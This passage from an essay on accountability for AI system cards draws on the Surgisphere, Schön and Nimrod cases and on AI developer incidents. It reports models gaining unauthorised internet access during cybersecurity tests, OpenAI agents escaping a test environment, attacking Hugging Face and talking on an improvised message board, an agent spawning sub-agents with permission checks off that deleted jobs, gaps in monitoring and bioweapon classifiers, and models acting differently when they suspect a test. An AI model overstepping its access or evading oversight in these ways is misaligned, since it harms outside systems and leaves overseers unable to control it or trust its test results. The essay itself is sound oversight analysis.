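The conditions in P2 also exclude some of the people who did most of the work. The engineer who ran an evaluation is often the best person to judge a challenge to its results, because they know what the logs contain and which mistakes are easy to make. That engineer probably has authorial warrant, in Mirończuk's sense, for the claims that rest on the evaluation.

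However, the engineer usually cannot order another team to repeat its tests, may not have permission to see that team's records, and cannot change a document the company has published. If an outsider asked about a different chapter, the engineer could pass the question on and follow up, but could not ensure that anyone resolved it. The engineer might meet criteria 1 and 2 and sincerely agree to criterion 4, but be unable to keep that agreement.

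The signatory's difficulty is the reverse, so a card could have dozens of contributors and several approvers and still have nobody who met all four criteria. Levy, Huebner and colleagues reach a similar result for radically collaborative science, because research has become too specialised for anyone to understand all of it. At an AI company, the problem comes partly from how the company divides up the jobs, which it could change. It could give evaluators the right to have corrections to their own results published. It could also ask a safety lead who helped design the tests, and who can order them repeated, to sign the card. This person would not understand everything in the card either, but might come close to meeting all four criteria.

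### How large author groups deal with the problem

Particle physics papers have had very long author lists for decades. In the experiment Hardwig describes, the few people who had worked most closely on the data wrote a draft. The other authors corrected it, and the team then met to argue about the methods of analysis and how to explain them to other physicists. With 99 authors, the people named on the paper could still take a real part in reviewing it.

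The collaborations at CERN are many times larger. At ATLAS, which runs one of the two biggest detectors there, a small editorial board questions the team that did the analysis. The whole collaboration can then comment on the draft before the leadership approves it for submission. A physicist on the author list may have done none of this for a particular paper. According to Habgood-Coote, the very long author list of the 2015 Higgs boson paper came from the membership of ATLAS and CMS, which runs the other detector. Many of those named had not worked on the research or read the paper, and a significant number had died by the time it appeared.

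These author lists do not meet ICMJE's criteria, because someone who has not read a paper has not reviewed it critically, and someone who has died cannot agree to help investigate questions about it. But physicists rely on the collaboration's procedures, rather than the author list, to show that a result was checked, and they hold the collaboration as a whole responsible for those procedures.

Habgood-Coote compares ICMJE's rule that every author is accountable for every claim with other ways of sharing accountability. The rule gives all authors a reason to check the whole paper, but it takes a great deal of effort. Holding one person accountable for everything, or each person for their own part, takes less effort but encourages less thorough checking. Holding the group accountable gives it a reason to set up internal review and quality control, and he thinks this may be the right choice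 for high-energy physics.

A developer that publishes under its own name has made much the same choice, and could reasonably adopt the editorial board too. The physicists' system is trustworthy because ATLAS and CMS study many of the same particles with different detectors, so each can expose the other's mistakes, and because neither has a product to sell. Those conditions would be harder for a developer to reproduce. When only one company has tested a model properly before release, outsiders have no second measurement to compare with its results. A group can also be formally accountable without any member feeling obliged to reply to a critic, which is the evasion criterion 4 was meant to prevent.

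The paper by Brundage and colleagues deals with the same problem in a footnote on its first page. It has 48 authors from more than 20 organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and several universities. Each contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section. The footnote says that, because the sections cover so many topics, being an author "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper", except for Miles Brundage, the corresponding author. The authors' organisations do not necessarily endorse the paper either.

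The other 47 authors have thus declined to vouch for the whole paper. This does not strictly conflict with criterion 4, because a person can disagree with a claim and still agree to help find out whether it is accurate. But the note includes no such agreement. A reader with a doubt about some section would naturally write to Brundage, who may not know the answer, and the note does not list which sections the other authors worked on.

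The note is still more informative than most bylines. Readers who recognise a famous name among the authors learn not to treat it as support for every recommendation, and that one identified person does endorse them all. A system card with a long contributor list could easily carry a similar note. But if that note made no exception like the one for Brundage, readers would learn only that no identified person endorsed the whole card.

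## Relying on evidence one did not produce

An executive who signs a system card relies on evidence that other people gathered. In his account of dependence on experts, Hardwig allows this if the executive has good reasons to trust those people, but he leaves open how to acquire such reasons. Three documented failures, in medicine, physics and military aviation, offer more practical guidance. In each, people put their names to someone else's evidence, which later proved false, unverifiable or badly incomplete. Unchecked trust probably turns out well most of the time, but three failures cannot show how often.

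### The hydroxychloroquine paper

On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine as treatments for COVID-19. One of its four authors, Sapan Desai, had founded Surgisphere, the Chicago company that supplied and analysed the patient data. The lead author, Mandeep Mehra, was a professor at Harvard Medical School. *The Rheumatologist* reported that several clinical trials stopped after the paper appeared and that the World Health Organization paused its own.

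Mehra and the other two authors from outside the company had seen results, but apparently not the data behind them. Marshall (2020), in *Fixing chains of trust in health research*, points out that only one author had access to the data and that their paper's contributions section made this clear. Any co-author, editor or reviewer could have objected before publication.

The co-authors could also have asked which hospitals had contributed, since the paper gave too little information about them, or looked into the company, Surgisphere. Reporters soon looked into it and found that several of its staff had no scientific credentials and that a contact form on its website led to a template for a cryptocurrency site, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The analysis was also open to question. *Thank you, James Watson. Thank you, Peter Ellis* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, asks why the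 co-authors trusted Surgisphere's statistics even if they trusted its data. It credits two outsiders, Watson and Ellis, with much of the work of exposing the paper.

CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* describes an open letter in which more than 100 clinicians and scientists called for independent validation. Mehra, Frank Ruschitzka and Amit Patel, the three authors from outside Surgisphere, then commissioned a review to establish where the data came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere refused to provide the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients, and the reviewers withdrew. In their *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020), the three wrote that they could "no longer vouch" for the data. The journal's editors later called the study "a monumental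 fraud". Mehra apologised for not doing enough to ensure that the source was suitable.

The three co-authors did roughly what criterion 4 asks. When questions arose, they sought an investigation, and when that failed they withdrew the paper, all within about two weeks. But they had never had adequate grounds for vouching for the data. Their response limited the damage, but trials had already stopped. An executive who promises to investigate any complaint about a system card could likewise keep that promise and still have released a dangerous model.

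### Rules on access to data

*The Lancet* changed its procedures that September. It now requires more than one author to have accessed and verified the data, and to be named to the editors as having done so, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Medical Xpress' *Lancet boosts review process after COVID study retraction* (2020) reported that the journal also expanded data sharing and promised that at least one reviewer would know the field in question.

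The Lancet's rule about authors would have stopped the Surgisphere paper unless the company had let someone else see the data. The Scientist's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal* quotes Mario Malički, an editor of a research integrity journal, who welcomed the changes but said they did not explain how the editors and reviewers, including a statistician, had missed problems that other researchers saw as soon as the paper came out. Access to the data would not have helped with those problems, because the evidence was already in the manuscript.

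ICMJE's section on data access, added in January 2026, is less demanding than *The Lancet*'s rule because authors need only be able to review the data, whether or not they do. It is stricter about collaborations between academic and non-academic institutions, where at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Contracts for sponsored research should explicitly provide for authors' access to the data. Editors may ask which authors had access.

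Such a contract would have exposed Surgisphere's confidentiality problem before publication. The provision on collaborations is also the most relevant to AI developers, because it means someone outside the company has seen the evidence. An equivalent for system cards would let an outside evaluator open the transcripts behind the developer's figures. Both sets of rules apply to authors, however, so a developer would have to extend them to a signatory who is not an author.

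### Schön's co-authors

Jan Hendrik Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies. His papers reported that organic materials could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors, but other laboratories could not reproduce the results. In spring 2002 physicists noticed that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike, and Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes the committee's findings. Bell Labs fired Schön after the committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined and called six of the others "troubling".

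With few exceptions, Schön had coated the devices, measured them and written the papers himself. The coating machine was at the University of Konstanz in Germany. But Christian Kloc, a co-author who grew the crystals, had watched him take measurements. Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, had asked for additional data and experimental details, and later acknowledged that this had not been enough.

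Asking for the original files might have revealed more, at least by the time of the inquiry. Schön told the committee that he had deleted them because his computer was short of storage, and he had no working devices left to test. The committee had to recover numbers from early drafts of the papers. In one figure, two curves supposedly showed measurements under different conditions, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96 at every point except one. A co-author who had the plotted values and a reason to check them could have found this by dividing one column by the other.

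The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct, because Schön had acted without their knowledge. It was less sure what they had owed their readers, because it found "no widely accepted standards of behavior" for co-authors. It judged each by expertise, seniority and level of participation, and called on physicists to establish such standards. It concluded that Batlogg had acted properly once people brought him explicit concerns, but wondered whether he should have insisted on exceptional validation earlier, given the attention such extraordinary results were bound to attract.

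These factors explain why the same degree of trust could be reasonable for Kloc and doubtful for Batlogg. Kloc sent crystals to groups around the world and could not supervise every measurement. The factors conflict for a chief executive who signs a system card, because the executive has the most seniority and often the least expertise and participation. The best way to reconcile them is probably to expect executives to commission checks they could not carry out themselves. Someone without the expertise to spot a false curve can be excused for missing it, but should still have asked whether anyone had checked.

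Bell Labs afterwards required its researchers to archive computer records and to post manuscripts on an internal server, where colleagues could comment. John Rowell, a former director, recalled that the laboratory had once reviewed papers internally far more strictly than universities did, and thought it had forgotten or abandoned some of those processes.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed and reached a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

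The aircraft had a safety case, which took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The last of the approvals that the Review criticised therefore came about a year and a half before the fire. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

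According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire risk from the hot pipe was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team signed off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that this happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The project team later rated the pipe hazard as tolerable.

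The approvers could have discovered a good deal by reading the reports, and more by talking to the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of the errors:

- The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the affected area, which had none.
- It assumed that the hot pipe was in use only when the engines started, whereas crews used it throughout the flight.
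- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the Review counted about 30 such leaks a year as early as 1988.

A Nimrod engineer would probably have noticed any of these within minutes. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped prepare the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Surgisphere's co-authors could not get the data even when they asked. The Nimrod approvers, however, already had the reports, and the crews were colleagues of the project team.

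### The people the Review named

The Review criticised ten individuals. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* summarises the findings on each:

- George Baber, who led the project team, had shown a "fundamental failure of leadership" and had not taken reasonable care in signing off.
- Michael Eagles, who was supposed to manage the work, had delegated it "wholesale" to Frank Walsh, a civilian without the experience or competence for it.
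- Walsh should never have been in that position, in the Review's view, but had also concealed his own mistakes.
- Martyn Mahy of QinetiQ had signed off reports, or approved their signing-off, without reading them, and his colleague Colin Blagrove had failed to prevent this.

Three managers at BAE Systems were responsible for the defective drafts and for misleading the customer. The remaining two, the most senior, were successive heads of defence logistics. The Review criticised them for pursuing a 20% cut in costs without enough thought for how it might affect safety, not for signing anything.

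Thompson objected to blaming whoever is at the top, and the Review avoided that by describing each person's fault separately. Someone who hid open hazards, someone who approved a report without reading it and someone who left a novice in charge had all contributed to the failure in different ways. The Review could make these distinctions because it could establish who had held which job and attended which meeting. An inquiry into a council's approval of an AI safety case would need similar records.

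### Safety cases as paperwork

None of the organisations expected to find anything seriously wrong. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years and people assumed that it was "safe anyway", so in preparing the safety case they documented what they already believed. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety" and argues that it was worse than having no document at all because it reassured people.

Many of his criticisms of military safety cases concern unusable documents. They were too long, partly because a "thud factor" justified the consultants' invoices, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors mostly checked whether the writers had followed the process. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard evidence that auditors tended to "chase paper trails"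 and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Timing can make this worse. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that people who treat a safety case as a paperwork exercise are likely to write it after the fact, when confirmation bias is hard to avoid. A developer that starts its safety case after training a model and announcing a release date would face much the same risk of bias.

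Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them short and readable, giving operators a major part in them, and writing them in-house instead of leaving them to contractors. AI developers already write their own safety cases, so the drafters know the system. The more likely weakness is that the drafters also want it released. His point about audits applies more directly to AI developers, because Anthropic's yearly external check covers only procedure. Judging by the Nimrod evidence, that is not enough without a separate check of the conclusions.

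### When reliance is reasonable

None of these people needed to repeat the work they approved. A few fairly modest precautions distinguish reasonable reliance from a nominal signature.

The signatory, or someone they choose, should be able to open the raw logs and transcripts without asking the team that produced the figures to select them. This access is useful even if rarely used, because a refusal or a missing file is itself a warning. For example, a refusal to share data led to the retraction of the hydroxychloroquine paper.

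An executive could check a sample of the numbers in a system card by having someone trace each one back to its logs and confirm which version of the model the testers used and how they did the scoring. The executive should choose the numbers, since staff would naturally offer the results they were surest of.

QinetiQ had the title of independent reviewer, but according to the Review it never clarified its role and sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting. A signatory should therefore ask what the reviewer read, how long they had and what they thought was wrong. If the reviewer had no criticisms, the document may be very good, or the reviewer may not have read it. METR disclosed how long it had access to Mythos 5.1, which helps a signatory answer the second question.

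Signatories need time to read, because nobody can assess a 200-page system card during a meeting. Haddon-Cave recommended discouraging PowerPoint because he thought it led audiences to watch instead of think. A company could easily record when the signatory received the final draft and when they approved it. A gap of two hours would suggest that they had not assessed it properly.

Approvers should receive a record of open issues. If the Nimrod reports had put the number of open hazards on the front page, it would have been hard to hide with a misleading presentation. Anthropic sends staff comments to the approvers along with a risk report, which serves a similar purpose. The record should also give a reason for closing each issue, because the Nimrod project team dealt with the hot pipe simply by giving it a milder label.

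How much of this is necessary depends on what would happen if the evidence were wrong. The Beasley committee's remark about Batlogg suggests that astonishing results deserve more scrutiny. That is sensible in physics but a poor guide to safety, where the dangerous mistake is often the expected answer. A finding that a new model is about as safe as the last one will surprise nobody at the company, and the Nimrod safety case surprised nobody when it wrongly concluded that the aircraft was safe.

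### Whether checks only move trust one step back

A sceptic could reply that precautions like these never remove the need for trust. An executive who has someone inspect the logs trusts both that person and whoever exported them. An outside reviewer relies on the access the company grants. Checking also has drawbacks. Donald Levy, editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics* at the time of the Schön affair, said that screening every paper for fraud would badly damage scientific progress. Another physicist, Arthur Hebard, observed that the trust that makes scientists easy to deceive also makes science efficient.

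A check that isn't conclusive can still be worthwhile if it makes errors more likely to be found, even though the sceptic is right that trust has to stop somewhere. Suppose a grading model misjudged 5% of its episodes. The probability that a random sample of *n* episodes includes at least one error is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 episodes and 92% for 50. If the model misjudged only 0.5%, a sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including an error. These are also the chances of finding an error if the person checking recognises every error they see.

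Small samples therefore expose common faults but usually miss rare ones. If Anthropic's grader had missed rewarded cheating in 0.06% of the coding episodes it passed, the same rate as it reported, someone would have to reread about 5,000 passed episodes for a 95% chance of finding one case. An executive who sees a clean sample of 50 learns something about the grader's general competence but almost nothing about whether the reported rate is accurate.

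Checks also make deception harder. Schön could replace measurements with a smooth curve because nobody asked for the underlying files. To satisfy a co-author who asked, he would have had to invent raw data that agreed with every published figure. Requests for evidence damaged both Schön and Surgisphere, even though investigators never obtained the full original data.

How much an additional check helps depends on where in the process it comes. Marshall observes that a chain of trust is somewhat resilient where several people, such as peer reviewers, can catch the same mistake, but weak where everything passes through one person. A second author with access to the data would have helped more than another reader of the hydroxychloroquine manuscript.

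The benefit also depends on the checkers not sharing a blind spot. If three organisations each had an independent, even chance of noticing a fault, all three would miss it only one time in eight. Three organisations handled the Nimrod safety case, but they all assumed that the aircraft was safe, and two of them took the third's word that the work was finished. The drafters, safety lead and chief executive of an AI company could easily all assume that their next model is safe. At least one checker should therefore be assigned to argue that the model is unsafe, with enough time and access to do it seriously.

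## Whether signatories can investigate and correct

Criterion 4 is a promise about what a person will do once somebody questions the work. To keep the promise, an executive needs authority, access to the records, competence and the power to correct the document. How developers have handled mistakes in their own documents is good evidence of whether an executive could do so. Most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 come from Anthropic, but it has disclosed more about failures in its safeguards than its rivals, so the imbalance does not mean it makes more mistakes.

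### Corrections to published documents

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and corrected it the next day. Besides the change to Eleos's findings, Anthropic fixed two typos in model names and renamed its internal version of a capability index, which readers could have confused with the public one. It also removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

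The quotation was in a section of anecdotes, so the mistake hardly affected the safety conclusions. But an executive could have read the card closely and still missed it, because Claude models write similarly and only someone with the transcript could tell which one had produced the sentence.

A more important correction came two days later, on April 10. It concerned the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis of misalignment risk that Anthropic had published with the card. The company clarified that its red-teaming of the system that monitors its models had covered one key component, not the full system. Readers of the first version could have thought that testers had tried to defeat the whole system and that Anthropic knew how well it held up. An approver with no technical background could have caught this by asking which parts the testers had attacked.

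Anthropic made these corrections to documents with no individual's name on the cover. Somebody noticed each mistake and got the text changed, which is most of what criterion 4 is for. However, a changelog does not show who noticed each mistake or which complaints the company considered and rejected. A reader who thinks they have found another error can see that Anthropic corrects some errors, but not whom to ask about theirs.

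Anthropic has named people on a document of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk from misaligned models as practice for reports that company policy might later require. The report named its four authors and two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, so a critic who thought the assessment too optimistic would have known which six people to contact. Anthropic published the internal review and one by METR with the report.

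Some corrections require a new investigation. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for METR. That set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incident as serious as the four.

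Members of Congress had asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar lists this among the questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. There had been others, and Anthropic published the correction in September. It had the authority and the records to get this right in July, but it had no check on whether the first search had covered every relevant transcript. It discovered the omission only because it was preparing evidence for an outside evaluator.

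### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic runs its models with blocking classifiers, separate programs meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It introduced them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not cover its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August 2026 risk report.

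The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, or around 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable people its safeguards are meant to stop.

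The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have caught. An executive who asked for a list of flagged conversations on these platforms would have received an empty one, which might have looked reassuring.

The gap is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had published. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections on its more capable models. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In another document on its safeguards, Anthropic said that it vets exempt users itself, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how they protect information.

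The contractors were exempt in practice, and Anthropic had not vetted them. The drafters may have meant only customers by "users", which would make the statement accurate as they understood it. But an ordinary reader would have concluded that only people Anthropic had vetted could use these models without the classifiers. Anthropic explained in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

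The February report was the first under the third version of Anthropic's policy, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably approved it. They had the authority to investigate the gap and correct the report, but apparently neither they nor the drafters knew there was anything to investigate. Tracing the report's figures back to the logs would probably not have helped, since the mistake was an omission. It would have been more useful to ask whether anyone could reach the models without going through the classifiers. An executive could have asked that without knowing any biology, and an engineer could have answered it by sending the same forbidden request through every platform.

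Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it investigated fairly thoroughly. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed during the eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

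The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this investigation. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Their questions about weapons would have looked like part of the job. Suppose the staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and one malicious contractor had written five of the 378. The staff would have had about a 34% chance of reading at least one of the five, and the reader would then have had to recognise it as malicious. A signatory who had promised to see the question resolved could reasonably have asked someone to read the other 348, which would take a few days.

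Anthropic also raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and warned that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Few companies publish a safety report that revises the previous one's conclusion. But the new rating appeared on August 14, about four months after the gap had closed. Criterion 4 sets no deadline for resolving a question, and the lack of a deadline matters more for a document about models in daily use than for a journal article.

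A second incident on the same platforms ended much sooner. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to the models. The key had worked for Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. In both cases the company could act once it knew about the problem, so the approvers needed better ways of finding out, and more authority would not have helped much.

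### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of Opus 4.6.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer to a question as a negative one.

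The miscount made little difference to the statistics. If 16 people chosen at random all answer no, up to 17% of their colleagues could still plausibly answer yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 15 people the figure is 18%. Either way, the survey could not have ruled out a sizeable minority who thought the model could do the work. But the miscount is the easiest of these faults for an approver to find. The chief executive could have asked for the 16 responses and compared them with the summary in a few minutes, without any expertise in surveys.

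METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It also relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that no one had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a field, and some of this evidence appeared only after the model's release. If it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. If an executive had vouched for this section in February, the statement would have been true in METR's view, but the executive would have lacked adequate grounds for it. An executive who had only promised to have challenges investigated could have kept that promise by responding to METR.

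Anthropic responded by planning changes to the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took these into account but still found the conclusion inadequately supported. By then METR had material that the public did not, including Anthropic's internal review of the report and details of how Anthropic had followed up with the survey's participants. METR published both reviews and recommended the original because it covered the report as first issued. METR (2026) had done much the same for the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, reviewing the February 11 version and a revised version from March 3. Readers can therefore see what an outside reviewer objected to before Anthropic changed the text, which a changelog alone would not show.

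METR reviewed two sections of the August report on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. Still, an outside review that the company can suppress is a weak safeguard against an executive who would rather not investigate a question, because the public might never learn that anyone had asked it.

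METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, the last day the Risk Report covered.

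That review came out almost four months after July 15, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then. The company could still correct its assessment of the July models, but an early warning is of little use if nobody can tell whether it should have been given until the next model is out. A signatory would need the outside check on a question like this before approving the report.

### Investigations without records

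Full access to a company's files does not help if nobody kept the relevant ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes an example. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. People found out because the jobs had disappeared.

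Anthropic believes the agent meant to remove only its own jobs and deleted the others by accident. Without a monitoring record, the company cannot confirm this, even if the chief executive orders an inquiry. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agent from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

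Where Anthropic does monitor traffic, it checks all of some kinds but only 0.2% of others. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic sampled at the lower rate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's case relies partly on noticing serious misbehaviour, although it did not notice its models' unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review.

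In those events, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, assembled the chronology from public sources. In May, staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". When the agents later crashed an internal server, OpenAI rebuilt it and wiped the message board as a side effect.

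Somebody at OpenAI had the authority to stop the evaluation in June, but the people closest to the evidence misjudged it. An executive would probably have followed their advice. Monitoring of the models' written reasoning might have supplied better evidence, but OpenAI did not run it on these evaluations. The company took a week to realise its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

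### The power to delay a release

If a system card is wrong about an unreleased model, the most effective correction is to hold the model back. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, appears to have that power. Under agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

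Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at trial in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for information or data before its final review. He reported no pushback. The less formal delays may be the more encouraging part of his testimony, because they mean that the committee could hold up a release just by asking a question that staff could not yet answer.

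The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and what OpenAI changed as a result. Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee gets enough information to use its power well. All the committee's members serve part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to support their oversight. It could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. The group campaigns on this issue, and the nonprofit could have such staff without disclosing them publicly. But part-time directors who depend on the company to tell them what has gone wrong are in much the same position as Anthropic's approvers were in February.

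A developer can also delay the document instead of the model. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an experimental release, but it did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments on safety testing and transparency it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had been through safety checks. The dispute was partly about whether an experimental release counts as a release. Either way, the public used the model for several weeks with no published card to read or dispute. If a company required an approved card before any public access, the person who approved it would be answerable from the first day.

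Approvers may also be able to settle a question by changing the standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give those actors significant uplift, but judged that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be the better measure of danger. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes relax its rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending. The Responsible Scaling Officer both proposes changes to the policy and approves the reports that apply it. The officer's signature would therefore be more credible if it came with a note of any threshold that had changed since the last report.

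### Limits on what a signatory can know

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. At two minutes a page it takes more than six hours to read, and an approver who wants to question the evidence needs longer. This is easier for the evaluators, because each can concentrate on the part they know.

Short schedules affect evaluators as much as signatories. In late July AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten of the runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. According to ai.rud.is, 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5. These actions were a main reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, but it published the rating before reviewing the transcripts, so its experts and executives were relying on the same outside account. Raising the rating was a sensible precaution, but nobody at the company could yet have explained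 what the model had been doing.

Anthropic also ran short of time to address problems it knew about. As with the September system card, it had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and acknowledged that these two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It then published the report with the review included. Readers could see the objections, but an author who accepted a referee's criticism of a journal article would normally have to revise the article before publication.

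Mythos 5 also disclosed that senior people argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it chose "low" because of its uncertainty. An executive who signed the report would therefore be answering for a judgment that went beyond the written arguments and that only people who took part in the discussion could fully explain.

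Redactions mainly restrict outsiders. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) let its internal reviewers and METR read the passages it withheld from the public, and its executives can presumably read anything they approve. In August the company listed ten controls that protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and redacted its caveats about six of them without identifying which six. The company has good reasons to hide weak points from thieves, but outsiders cannot challenge a caveat they have not seen. A signatory will therefore receive fewer questions about the redacted parts and has more reason to have them checked independently.

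In a large share of the Mythos 5.2 test transcripts that cheema discusses, awareness of being tested had apparently shaped a choice the model made. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can produce results that are accurate but misleading. The figures in the card would match the logs, but the engineer who ran the test would know no more than the chief executive about how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test.

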